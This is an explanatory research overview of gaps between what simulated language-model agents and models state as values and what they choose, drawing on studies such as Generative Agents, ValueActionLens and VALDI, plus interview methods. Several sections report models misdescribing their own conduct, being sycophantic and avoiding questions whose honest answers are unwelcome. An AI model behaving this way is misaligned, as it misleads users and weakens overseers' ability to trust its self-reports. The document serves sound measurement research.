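# Gaps between what simulated language-model agents say they value and what they do

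## The two records of a simulated agent's values

A simulated agent is a character that a language model plays inside a computer simulation. The software supplies the character's name, history and surroundings, gives the model a description of the current situation, and turns the model's replies into events that other characters can notice. Researchers use groups of these agents to simulate small towns or online forums, mostly to test social theories or prototype social systems before real people use them.

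A simulation run gives the researcher two kinds of evidence about what an agent values, interviews and the action log. In an interview, the researcher asks the agent, outside the events of the simulation, what it cares about or what it would do. The action log records each choice the agent made, with the time and the situation. The two often differ. An agent may say that helping others matters more to it than anything else, yet during the same simulated days walk past most of the neighbours who need help. The value-action gap is the score for a value based on the interview (the stated value) minus the score for the same value based on the logged choices over the same period (the enacted value).

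### How a simulated agent works

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known design, in which twenty-five agents live for two game days in a virtual town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a persona, written as one paragraph of text. John Lin's paragraph introduces him as a pharmacy shopkeeper "who loves to help people", then lists his wife, his son, his neighbours and a colleague with whom he talks politics. The software splits the paragraph at the semicolons and stores each phrase as a memory, so John's love of helping people is initially stored in the same way as his neighbours' names.

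Whatever the agent later perceives or does goes into the same store, one sentence at a time. The store soon outgrows what a model can usefully read at once, so before each decision the software has to pick a few entries. Park and colleagues give every memory a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the software last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory is new (tidying a room got a 2, asking a crush on a date an 8). Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation, using the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts. The software rescales all three scores to a range of 0 to 1 and includes the top-scoring memories that fit in the prompt.

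A memory's recency score resets each time it is retrieved, so a memory in regular use keeps a high score, while one not retrieved for a week falls to about 43 per cent of its initial score, before rescaling. The score of a line such as "loves to help people" could therefore decline if the agent's daily events seldom trigger its retrieval. Many prompts also include a short summary of the agent's goals and disposition, which offers some protection, but that summary also changes as memories accumulate.

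Agents also acquire new statements about themselves, which Park and colleagues call reflections. The software generates them when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times per game day. It gives the model the agent's latest hundred memories and prompts it for high-level questions they could answer. It then retrieves material on each question and has the model draw conclusions that cite the supporting memories. One reflection, about a student named Klaus Mueller, was that he is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The software stores reflections with the agent's other memories, ranks them together for retrieval, and can use reflections as evidence for further ones.

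The last step is the action. In Smallville, the model writes a sentence describing what the agent is doing, and the software translates it into movement and changes to objects. Other simulations offer a menu. In *Lyfe Agents* (Kaiya, Naim and colleagues, 2023), the model first picks an option, such as talking or moving, together with a subgoal, and the agent stays with that option until a stopping rule ends it. In a third arrangement, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured command such as "transfer" with a recipient and an amount, and the software executes it. The format matters a good deal for inferring values from the log later, because a menu shows the researcher what else the agent could have done, and a free-text log doesn't list the alternatives.

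The model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, stay the same throughout the run. What happens to John Lin changes only the text that the model receives the next time it plays him. Sampling makes the output vary from one call to the next, but a lasting change has to come through the context, which consists of the persona, memories, reflections, plans and current scene. Kaiya and colleagues staged a murder mystery that shows this. Their agents began with suspicions that came from their background stories. Those that obtained a witness's account of a bloody knife named a different culprit when interviewed afterwards. Other agents never received the account, or failed to store or retrieve it. An agent can likewise fail to receive, store or retrieve an event that bears on its values.

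### What the interview and the log each capture

Park and colleagues also introduced the interview as a research instrument for such agents. They asked their agents twenty-five questions in five groups: self-knowledge ("Give an introduction of yourself"), memory, plans, reactions to hypothetical events such as a burning breakfast, and reflections on other people. A hundred human judges then ranked the answers by how believable they were, and placed those from the full agent above those from versions with parts of the memory switched off and those that crowdworkers had written in character.

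An answer can be believable for a character and still contradict the log of what the agent did. Park and colleagues checked some answers against the record. They asked every agent whether it knew about a Valentine's Day party that one of them, Isabella Rodriguez, was organising, and for each yes they looked for the conversation in which the agent had heard of it. The record supported every yes. Some answers did leave out things the agent had heard. For example, Rajiv Patel said he had not followed the local election closely, although he had heard about a candidate.

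An interview question is both what the agent has to answer and the query that determines which memories reach the model. When the researchers asked Isabella what she was passionate about these days, the system retrieved memories about making people feel welcome, and her answer followed them. A customer who needs a favour at closing time would trigger the retrieval of other memories. The stated and enacted values can therefore rest on quite different prompts, even though they come from the same agent and the same store of memories. This is perhaps the plainest reason to expect some gap between them before anyone has measured it.

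The log records what the agent chose, when, where, and who else was there, but not its motives, unless the researchers also save the model's reasoning. It also includes talk between agents. If John promises a neighbour that he will deliver her medicine, the promise is an action inside the simulation, because she may now wait at home for it, whereas the same words to the researcher are an interview answer. An agent that nobody asked for help will have no record of either helping or refusing, so the researcher also has to count opportunities, meaning logged situations in which the agent could have acted for or against the value.

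Isabella's party was an early example of a gap. Five of the twelve invited agents came, and Park and colleagues interviewed the seven who didn't. Three cited other commitments, including Rajiv, a painter who was busy with an upcoming show. The other four expressed interest in the party but had not planned to attend on the day. This is thin evidence, since it comes from four agents in a single run and an interest in a party is not a value. The gap may not even concern motivation. If the software did not retrieve the memory of the invitation when it drew up the day's plan, the plan would have omitted the party whatever the agent "wanted".

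### What counts as a value

Most of this research uses the definition of a value from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's *Basic Human Values*: a desirable goal that applies across situations, varies in importance from person to person, and serves as a guiding principle. Schwartz distinguishes ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) cites evidence for the theory from 82 countries, and *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) splits the ten values into nineteen.

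The running example is benevolence, which means concern for the welfare of the people one deals with regularly, such as family, friends and colleagues. Concern for strangers and for nature belongs to universalism. John Lin is a convenient case because his persona description includes a sentence that explicitly expresses something close to benevolence, so readers can check whether his conduct matches it.

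One kind act is not enough to show that an agent values benevolence, because a single act can have several causes. A value is a goal that applies across situations, so it should be evident in what an agent does at the pharmacy counter, at home and in the street. Schwartz points out that benevolence and conformity can both lead to cooperation, the first out of concern for others and the second to avoid trouble for oneself. A simulated agent may also cooperate because of its underlying model. Park and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests politely, had made their agents too cooperative. Isabella received suggestions for a Shakespearean reading session and a professional networking event at her party. Neither fitted her character, but she rarely said no. If nearly every agent in town agrees to nearly everything, agreement is weak evidence of one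 agent's benevolence. Occasions when helping requires a sacrifice are better evidence, such as when a neighbour needs John during his busiest hour and benevolence competes with achievement. An agent would have to help on several such occasions, of different kinds, before we could say that it values benevolence.

### The same gap in people

Social psychologists encountered this problem long before language models existed. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to ask the establishments whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. About nine in ten of the 128 that replied said no.

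The study became the standard illustration of people saying one thing and doing another, but it has a serious flaw. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, recount Dillehay's 1973 objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the guests. LaPiere may have compared a manager's answer with a waiter's behaviour. The letter also asked about a whole category of people, while the staff had met two travellers accompanied by LaPiere.

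A simulation can avoid the first of these mistakes because the researcher knows exactly which agent acted and which one answered. But the researcher can still make it by accident if the interview prompt contains only John's persona and the action prompt also contains his memories, since the respondent and the shopkeeper are then, in effect, two different characters.

Corey's 1937 study avoided Dillehay's problem by measuring attitudes and conduct in the same students. He recorded their attitudes to cheating at the start of a semester, then let them score their own tests, which gave them repeated chances to cheat. Their attitudes and conduct were almost uncorrelated. Ajzen and colleagues would class this as evaluative inconsistency, in which a general attitude fails to predict a particular act. LaPiere's case was a literal inconsistency, because the establishments said they would refuse guests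 but did not. An agent that expresses interest in a party and stays away comes close to the literal kind. A mismatch between John's professed love of helping and his conduct at the counter would be the evaluative kind.

Later work found stronger links between attitudes and behaviour, partly because researchers followed Ajzen and Fishbein's rule that the two should be measured at the same level of generality. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), a meta-analysis of 797 studies, put the mean correlation at .41 for acts of average difficulty under average social pressure, which means that attitudes accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Heavier pressure and greater difficulty both weakened the link.

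Values are broader than attitudes, which concern particular things or acts, and how closely they predict behaviour depends on the value. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) found that stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviours that express them, while benevolence was only marginally related to its own. Social pressure is a plausible reason, since most people behave decently to friends and colleagues whether or not they rank benevolence high. So we shouldn't expect a person's benevolence score to predict helpfulness closely, and it would be odd to hold a simulated agent to a stricter standard when the aim is to imitate people.

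The human figures are correlations, so they measure how well one record predicts the other, not how far apart the two are. If every agent in a town overstated its benevolence by the same amount, stated and enacted values would correlate perfectly, even though every agent would have a gap in the sense defined above.

Researchers disagree even about what LaPiere found. *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that he was criticizing questionnaires, because he took the tendency to act as the true attitude and doubted that a questionnaire could measure it. *Not all attitudes are created equal* (Sechrest, 2010) quotes his complaint that social attitudes are seldom more than "a verbal response to a symbolic situation". The phrase describes a simulated agent's interview answers well, but it also describes the agent's actions, which are text that a model produces in reply to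 a described scene. The two records come from different prompts, and an action, unlike an interview answer, changes what happens next in the simulation. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025), which brought the human concept to language models, treats "values" and "actions" as constructs for measurement and does not claim that a model holds values as a person does.

### Gap and drift

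The value-action gap is easy to confuse with value drift, a lasting change in an agent's values during a simulation that exceeds the variation between repeated measurements. Suppose a researcher measures John's benevolence in two waves, each consisting of an interview and the matching stretch of log, and scores both records from 0 to 1. The researcher would compare the interview and log scores within a wave to look for a gap, and compare scores across waves to look for drift.

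| What happens | Stated value | Enacted value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap, no drift | 0.9, then 0.9 | 0.4, then 0.4 | 0.5, then 0.5 |
| Drift, no gap | 0.9, then 0.5 | 0.9, then 0.5 | 0, then 0 |
| Only conduct changes | 0.9, then 0.9 | 0.9, then 0.4 | 0, then 0.5 |
| Only answers change | 0.9, then 0.4 | 0.4, then 0.4 | 0.5, then 0 |

In the top row, John is as unhelpful at the end as he was at the start, and he still says he is just as kind. In the second row, he has become less benevolent and his answers have changed to match, so the gap stays the same and a researcher who tracked only the gap would miss the change. In the bottom row, the gap shrinks only because John has stopped claiming to help people. He helps them no more than before, so a shrinking gap is not necessarily an improvement.

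The architecture gives some idea of how these patterns could arise. If John has stored a reflection that he no longer has time for his neighbours, he might retrieve it both in an interview and at the counter, which would lower both scores. A sudden rush of customers might change his conduct but not his answers, in which case it is debatable whether his values have changed.

Isabella's case shows that a single measurement can establish little about drift. After two days of suggestions from other agents, she told the interviewer that she was very interested in English literature, and Park and colleagues concluded that the other agents' interests had shaped hers. That may be right, but an agent that seldom says no might have given the same reply on the first morning, and only an interview then could have ruled this out.

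Anyone who has both records faces three questions. The first is how to match them so that the interview and the coded actions concern the same value, the same kind of situation and the same days. The second is which record to trust if they still disagree after matching, and whether either should be called the agent's "real" values. The third, which requires several waves of data, is whether the gap changes during the run by more than sampling and coding error would produce.

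## How large the gap is when models are tested once

Most measurements of the gap between what language models say and what they do come from tests without a simulated town, memory or other agents. The researcher asks a model about a value in one prompt, gives it a choice in another, and compares the answers. This gives a rough idea of the underlying model's gap before a persona and a week of simulated events can change it, but it can't show whether the gap grows over time.

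### Agreeing with a value and choosing an action

ValueActionLens, a test built by Shen and colleagues, covers 132 settings, each pairing one of twelve countries with one of eleven topics, such as work, religion or health. It uses 56 specific values from Schwartz's theory, such as "helpful", "loyal" and "social power". For each value in each setting, a language model wrote one action that expresses agreement with the value and one that expresses disagreement, for a total of 14,784 actions.

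The model under test then does two tasks. In the first, the prompt tells it to suppose that it comes from, say, Nigeria, names a topic, and asks how strongly it agrees with the value. In the second, it sees the two actions in shuffled order and picks one. Shen and colleagues ran eight wordings of each task, averaged the answers and reduced each average to "agree" or "disagree", so every model ended up with 7,392 pairs of answers. They scored the pairs with a measure called F1:

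F1 = 2 × (pairs with "disagree" in both tasks) / (2 × (pairs with "disagree" in both tasks) + mismatched pairs)

A model that never contradicted itself would have an F1 score of 1. Scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, and Shen and colleagues put the score for random answers at about 0.3. The formula leaves out every pair in which the model accepted the value twice, so a score of 0.56 does not mean the model was consistent 56 per cent of the time. Because models accepted most of the values, a low F1 can occur even when only 14 to 19 per cent of all pairs mismatch.

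F1 also doesn't show the direction of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed a value and then picked the action against it 903 times, and rejected a value and then picked the action in favour of it 203 times. GPT-3.5-turbo did the first 36 times and the second 1,385 times. Three of the seven models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, acted on values they had rejected more often than they acted against values they had endorsed, so the results don't show that models generally claim more than they do.

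Some of the mismatches may come from wrong labels on the actions. In one example about work in India, a model disagreed with "social power" and then chose an action in which the speaker makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. The accompanying explanation described this as dominance, but the action could just as well be that of an ordinary manager. Shen and colleagues had people from nine of the countries check a sample of 90 actions, and the checkers accepted 88 per cent as correct expressions of the labelled stance. That leaves an error rate of 12 per cent, which is not far below the mismatch rate. Wrong labels won't always produce mismatches, but they could account for a fair number of them.

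Scores also varied within a single model. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 in the American settings and 0.47 in the Philippine ones. Its answers and choices matched well on "helpful" and "responsible" but poorly on "loyal", although Schwartz places all three under benevolence. A single benevolence score for a simulated pharmacist like John Lin could hide similar differences.

ValueActionLens tests each value on its own, whereas most real decisions set one value against another. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested choices between values in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write an action for each of Schwartz's ten values in response to each request. They then arranged the actions into 15,000 four-option questions, with each option representing a different value. In one case, a separated mother writes that her son's father is taking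 the boy to his new partner's house to play on a bouncy castle, although they had agreed that he would consult her. The options include insisting on a say in all such plans, proposing a meeting to revisit the agreement, and reminding the father of family traditions.

Huang and colleagues measured each enacted value as the share of questions in which a respondent picked that value's action. They measured stated values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents read forty short descriptions of people and rate how similar each is to themselves. Ten models and 55 people took both tests, and the analysis included the 47 people who passed the attention checks. The questionnaire scores and the choices correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

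The models were therefore slightly less consistent than the people, but a difference of 0.09 means little when each correlation is calculated from only ten values. The human figure equals the 0.41 from the meta-analysis of attitudes and behaviour. This is probably a coincidence, since the meta-analysis examined whether people with stronger attitudes act on them more, while Huang and colleagues examined whether the values that rank high on one test also rank high on the other.

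Their other results make the weak correlation harder to interpret. The ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones, made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 or higher between every pair. The average human profile also correlated with the average model profile at 0.99. Huang and colleagues think alignment training has made the models' values converge, but some of the options may be better advice than others. Proposing a meeting is a sensible reply to the mother whichever value a person ranks highest. If most respondents pick the sensible options, their choices will correlate weakly with their questionnaire answers even if their values are perfectly coherent. The quality of the options can't fully explain the choices, though, because individual people differed widely. People also gave the same answer to a repeated scenario only 69 per cent of the time,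 so some of the gap between their stated values and their choices is ordinary inconsistency.

A second experiment in the same study had models play characters, as simulated agents do. Huang and colleagues named a value and told four of the models to pick the option that best expressed it. The models picked the right option 88.7 per cent of the time on average. They did somewhat worse when the prompt told them to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped the most, by 3.9 per cent on average and 6.6 per cent for achievement. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance", but the drop seems small compared with the models' improvement over guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time.

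### General self-descriptions and particular conduct

Personas had much less effect on behaviour in an earlier study by Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*. It concerns personality traits, which describe how someone tends to behave, where values describe what someone considers important. Twelve instruction-tuned models filled in questionnaires on self-regulation and on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They then did tasks adapted from psychology, which yielded five measures of behaviour:

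- Risk-taking was the number of cards the model chose to turn over, out of 32, when some carried penalties.
- Stereotyping was the tendency to pair the names of one social group with good words and those of another with bad ones.
- Sycophancy was how often the model dropped its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.
- Two measures of honesty compared the model's confidence in a factual answer with its accuracy, and with its confidence when it reviewed the answer.

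Research on people gives an expected direction for many of the links between traits and tasks. For example, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. In the models, about 24 per cent of the links were statistically significant, and only 52 per cent of those ran in the human direction, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. No trait was a dependable predictor. Agreeableness did best, with 62 per cent of its links in the human direction, and neuroticism did worst, with 45 per cent, but the margins of error for all the traits included 50 per cent. Openness had links in the human direction with stereotyping, sycophancy and one of the honesty measures, but these were rarely significant. Qwen3 235B was the only model that did clearly better than chance, at 82 per cent.

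Han and colleagues then gave the models an agreeable persona and tested whether they could detect it from the models' scores. Agreeableness scores on the questionnaire made it easy to detect, with regression coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4, but sycophancy scores barely helped, with coefficients between −0.05 and 0.32. A persona high in self-regulation likewise changed the models' answers about self-regulation but not the number of cards they turned over.

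Huang and colleagues found that models followed a persona's value in most of their choices. Their result probably differs from this one because their instruction applied more directly to the choice. They named the value, and one of the four options expressed it. In the sycophancy task, the model had to apply "agreeable" to a situation that didn't mention it. John Lin's case is similar, because his persona includes a love of helping people, but nothing tells him that a customer arriving at closing time is a matter of "benevolence".

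A broad trait and a narrow task are also a poor match under Ajzen and Fishbein's rule that both measurements should be equally general. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) tested a more fine-grained questionnaire. Within a single session, the link between self-reports and behaviour was as strong as the one meta-analyses have found between people's intentions and actions, and about ten times as strong as with the Big Five under the same conditions. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy but held up for implicit bias and honest confidence. In the single-session sycophancy test, the model may have been matching its behaviour to the answers still visible in its context.

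But closer matching doesn't always help. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) linked each scenario to specific questionnaire statements and had people check the match, yet the self-reports of 25 models still predicted their behaviour poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a similar result with questions written for models instead of people.

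### Reasoning before the reply

A model might act against its stated values because it replies before considering them. If so, reasoning first should help. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested this in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, using their VALDI framework on 4,941 requests for advice. For each request, the model marks each of Schwartz's ten values as one to encourage, discourage or treat as neutral when advising that user. It then writes a reply, either directly or after four steps of written reasoning. Two other models judge the reply. One identifies the values in it, then the other decides whether the reply encourages or discourages them.

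Rakshit and colleagues scored the match with an F1 averaged over the three categories, so the numbers aren't comparable with those from ValueActionLens. Random answers would get about 0.3. On a common set of 500 requests the results were:

| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

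Reasoning lowered the match in three models and raised it in Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the four. The changes were small, but statistical tests indicate that they are unlikely to be due to chance. A possible explanation is that some values raised in the reasoning were left out of the reply. In GPT-4o, this happened often with stimulation, power and achievement, and less often with security and universalism. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training for safe and socially acceptable output may filter these values out of the reply.

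The scoring probably creates part of this gap because it treats a value absent from the reply as neutral. If a model marks six values as worth encouraging and then writes short advice that touches on three of them, the other three count as mismatches, even though nothing in the advice goes against them. GPT-4o's direct replies were off by a total of about 3.4 steps across the ten values on average, where one step is the distance from "encourage" to "neutral". Its benevolence score stayed near the random level even though it often endorsed benevolence. Leaving benevolence out of a reply is a much weaker inconsistency than advising someone to be unkind, but the score doesn't distinguish between them.

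Rakshit and colleagues also tried to repair the mismatch. In one version of their system, an auditor compares the finished reply with the model's stated values and has a model rewrite it. In another, the auditor corrects the reasoning, and the model writes a new reply from the corrected reasoning. Rewriting the reply raised GPT-4o's score from 0.451 to 0.539 after one round and 0.577 after two. Correcting the reasoning barely changed the score, which was 0.432 before, 0.431 after one round and 0.444 after two. Doing both gave 0.533 after one round and 0.521 after two.

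The system used the same judge to guide the rewriting and score the result, so some of the gain may come from fitting the replies to that judge. Human raters provide a partial check. They compared pairs of replies to 60 requests without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they preferred the reply after one round of rewriting to the direct reply 68 per cent of the time. When the alternative was the original reply after reasoning, they preferred the reply from corrected reasoning 57 per cent of the time and the reply from the combined method 72 per cent of the time. So the raters also saw more benefit in editing the reply than in editing only the reasoning.

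A reply naturally matches a list of values better after someone edits it to match. The equivalent in a simulated town would be for an auditor to correct John's action before the software carries it out. The gap between his stated values and his actions would shrink, but the log would then partly record the auditor's choices.

### Described, performed and simulated actions

"Action" means quite different things in these studies. In ValueActionLens and *Knowing But Not Doing*, the model picks a sentence describing what someone would do, but nobody carries out the action. VALDI comes somewhat closer to real conduct because models do give advice, although the user would have to act on it. *The Personality Illusion* includes both imagined and real behavior. Its cards are imaginary, but a model that gives up its answer because a user disagrees is actually being sycophantic.

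Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, studied performed actions, where the model has to carry out what it chooses. They criticize an earlier experiment for treating answers to a hypothetical trolley problem as "revealed" preferences, because the model had no reason to think the choice was real. In their experiments, each of twenty models named its choice on the first line and then started on the task.

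The first experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same job. For the same length of output, the models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version when the job was tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as writing crossword clues. This difference was larger in more capable models. In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They nearly always preferred questions that Wang and colleagues had designed to elicit the kind of writing models produce when they can choose the topic, and they tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The third experiment offered pairs of professional tasks, and the models favoured scientific and technical work over real estate.

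Wang and colleagues didn't ask the models what they valued, so the models' avoidance of unwelcome truths can't be compared with a stated commitment to honesty. The models also didn't always complete the tasks they chose, because the researchers saved money by cutting off the professional tasks after 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. The models had no information about this limit when they chose.

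Two other studies compare stated preferences with consequential choices, with different results. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated their motivation for individual tasks and, in separate sessions, chose between two tasks and did the one they picked. When a model chose the same task on both of two attempts, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. When its choice changed, the two ratings didn't differ significantly. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) used models' choices under uncertainty to estimate how they trade off different outcomes, such as a false alarm against a missed case. These estimates described the models' later actions substantially better than the trade-offs the models had stated. Models may find it easier to report which of two tasks they would pick than to say how much worse one kind of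 mistake is than another. If so, interview questions about particular choices would produce smaller gaps than questions about priorities.

The models themselves are another reason for caution in using any of these numbers today:

| Study | What the model does | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Picks one of two described actions | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B, a distilled DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4 |
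| Huang and colleagues | Picks one of four described actions | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6, GLM-4.5 |
| Han and colleagues | Does adapted laboratory tasks | Four Llama 3 models, three Qwen 2.5 models, Qwen3 235B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
| Rakshit and colleagues | Writes advice | GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B |
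| Wang and colleagues | Chooses a task and starts on it | Twenty, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |

By October 2026 all of these models had successors. GPT-3.5-turbo, which set the bottom of the range in ValueActionLens, dates from early 2023, and GPT-4o, which appears in four of the five studies, dates from 2024. The only 2026 models in the table are in the study by Wang and colleagues, which includes no stated values. They found that more capable models made contradictory choices less often, but a model can choose consistently and still describe its choices wrongly.

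A simulated action is one an agent chooses inside a running simulation, where the software carries it out, other agents can respond to it, and it may enter the agent's memory. The actions in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) partly fit this definition because they take place in a grid world, where a move changes the situation the agent faces next, though this world is still much simpler than a town full of other agents.

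Suppose a neighbour asks John Lin to bring her medicine after closing time. In a test of described actions, the prompt would contain her request and two or more possible replies, one of them kind. In a free-text simulation, John has to come up with the kind reply himself, and the prompt may also contain a recent reflection about being overworked. If he refuses, she may stop asking, and he will have fewer chances to help her later in the run. The models tested by Wang and colleagues had to carry out a task, not just choose a described action, but the task ends with the output and nothing carries over to the next trial.

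It is hard to predict whether all this makes the gap larger or smaller. In people, difficulty and social pressure weaken the link between attitudes and behaviour, and both are common in a town. But an agent that remembers promising to help may be more consistent than a model that starts every prompt afresh. A researcher could find out how much the town contributes by giving the same model the situations from John's log as isolated prompts, with his persona but without his memories. If the model helps the neighbour there but John doesn't in the simulation, the model's general tendencies probably don't fully explain John's behaviour.

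## Interviewing the agent without changing it

In one-off tests of a model, researchers usually put each question in a fresh prompt, so an answer can't influence a later choice. A simulated agent has a memory, so an interview can be stored there and influence what the agent does later. The researcher also has to decide which memories the model reads before it answers, what to ask, which answers to allow, and who appears to be asking. Any of these decisions can change the value the agent states, and therefore the gap, even if the agent's conduct stays the same.

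### Running agent or forked copy

Suppose a researcher pauses the town on the second morning and asks John Lin how much he cares about helping his neighbours. He answers that he always makes time for them. If the software treats the researcher like any other visitor, it stores that answer in John's memory. That afternoon, a neighbour asks him for a favour at closing time. The stored answer is recent and close in meaning to her request, so the software will probably retrieve it and include it in the prompt the model uses to generate John's action. If he helps, the interview may have caused the kind act recorded in the log.

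Deleting the conversation afterwards doesn't fully undo the interview's effects. In the Smallville design, a question about helping people retrieves memories on that subject and resets their recency scores, so they would rank a little higher for the rest of the day even after the deletion. The interview also creates new memories, which count towards the total that triggers a reflection. John might therefore reflect on his own kindness earlier, and that reflection would remain after the conversation was deleted.

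It is safer to interview a forked copy of the agent and discard it afterward. To make the copy, the researcher saves everything that the software could later put in a prompt or use to select a prompt's contents: the memories and their retrieval times, the summary of the agent's character, the current plan, the scene and the clock. The copy starts from this saved state and answers the questions, while the original agent continues from the same state without receiving them. The model doesn't need to be copied, because its weights don't change.

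It is unclear how much remembering an interview would change John's conduct, because the evidence is indirect and mixed. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, self-reports were linked to sycophancy only within a single session, which suggests that answers still in view can influence behaviour. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tried to use this influence in *Mind the Gap*. They had models rank sixteen values, gave each model its own ranking as an instruction, and had it choose between actions in moral dilemmas. A few small models followed their rankings slightly better than before, but many models, including all the Claude models, followed them less well.

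But a ranking of sixteen values is a clumsy reminder, and a single remembered promise might work better. Mahajan and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which similar instructions improved the match by about 23 per cent with three values but only 4 per cent with six.

Since the effect could go either way, it makes sense to fork by default and measure the effect in a separate set of runs. The researcher starts several runs from the same initial state. In half of them, the researcher interviews only forked copies, and in the other half interviews the running agents at the same moments and lets them remember. The comparison should use enacted values, because a remembered interview could change later answers as well as conduct. If John's enacted benevolence averages 0.4 with forked interviews and 0.6 with remembered ones, the interviews probably made him more helpful, provided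 that runs within each half differ by much less than 0.2. A few more runs with a remembered interview about something unrelated, such as breakfast, would show whether the topic matters or any interruption has the same effect.

### Which memories the agent has when it answers

A forked copy has all of John's memories, but the model reads only those that the software puts in the prompt. In *Lyfe Agents*, Kaiya and colleagues prepared agents for an interview by retrieving the fifteen memories most relevant to the opening question and having the model summarize them. The agent then talked to a character called "the interviewer", and the software updated the agent's memory and summary after each question.

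This procedure gives the agent a coherent view of its situation, but it also gives the opening question a lot of influence. If the researcher first asks about kindness, the summary will be about kind acts, and John will still see it when asked about his business next. The researcher can avoid this by using a new copy of the agent for each question, or by building every summary from the same neutral question, such as "What has happened since yesterday?"

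One of Kaiya and colleagues' simulations shows how retrieval can make a commitment look weak. Eight students had to decide which school club to join, and the software gave one of them, Lorenzo, the goal of founding an anime club. In three interviews before the run, he chose the anime club once and gave no clear choice twice. Kaiya and colleagues report that he often named a "Sakuramachi club", after the town, apparently because of other cultural interests in his background story. After the simulation, which they ran six times, he chose the anime club in 78 per cent of interviews. Lorenzo had the goal from the start, but his conversations about the club during the run may have given him more relevant memories to retrieve when interviewed. A researcher who compared only the two sets of answers could mistake this for value drift.

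Kaiya and colleagues asked each question three times, resetting the agent each time, and treated answers that stayed the same as more resilient. Repeating questions is good practice because one answer is only one sample from the model, but three is still a small number. An agent equally likely to give either of two answers will give the same one all three times in a quarter of cases. An agent may also repeat an answer because its memory contains nothing relevant to the question. Fatima and Aaliyah, two other students, were undecided in all three interviews before the run, when their memories contained nothing about either club. Afterwards, each chose one of the clubs in more than half of her interviews.

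When measuring the gap between what an agent says and does, it is most important that the interview and the action draw on similar memories. A researcher can check this by interviewing two sets of copies of the agent. One set gets the memories that the interview question retrieves, and the other gets the memories that a neighbour's request at closing time would retrieve. If John sounds devoted to his neighbours in the first set and harassed in the second, part of his gap comes from differences in which memories are retrieved.

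### What to ask

An interviewer can ask an agent how important a value is, what the agent would do in a specified situation, or what it has done. Each type of question needs a different comparison with the log.

| Question about | Example for John Lin | What to compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | "Which matters more to you, being there for the people around you or running a successful pharmacy?" | How often he helped, over many kinds of opportunity, when helping cost him business |
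| Predicted conduct | "You are closing up when a neighbour asks you to bring her medicine across town. What do you do?" | What he did in logged situations of the same kind |
| Past conduct | "Who has asked you for something since yesterday morning, and what did you do?" | The log for the same period, event by event |

Questions about importance come closest to Schwartz's definition of a value as a goal that applies across situations, so no single action can confirm or refute the answer. Under Ajzen and Fishbein's rule, the researcher needs to compare the answer with behavior across an equally broad set of opportunities. A log in which John faced only two requests, both for medicine, is too narrow for this comparison.

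An agent's prediction of its own conduct is easier to match with what it does, but the interviewer's description will usually leave out something the agent would face in the town, such as a queue of customers. To avoid this, the researcher can fork John when a real opportunity arises and show the copy the scene exactly as the software describes it. The copy says what it would do, and the running agent then acts. The two prompts differ only in that one asks for a prediction and the other for an action. Sampling can still make the prediction and the action disagree, so the researcher should question several copies and let several others act.

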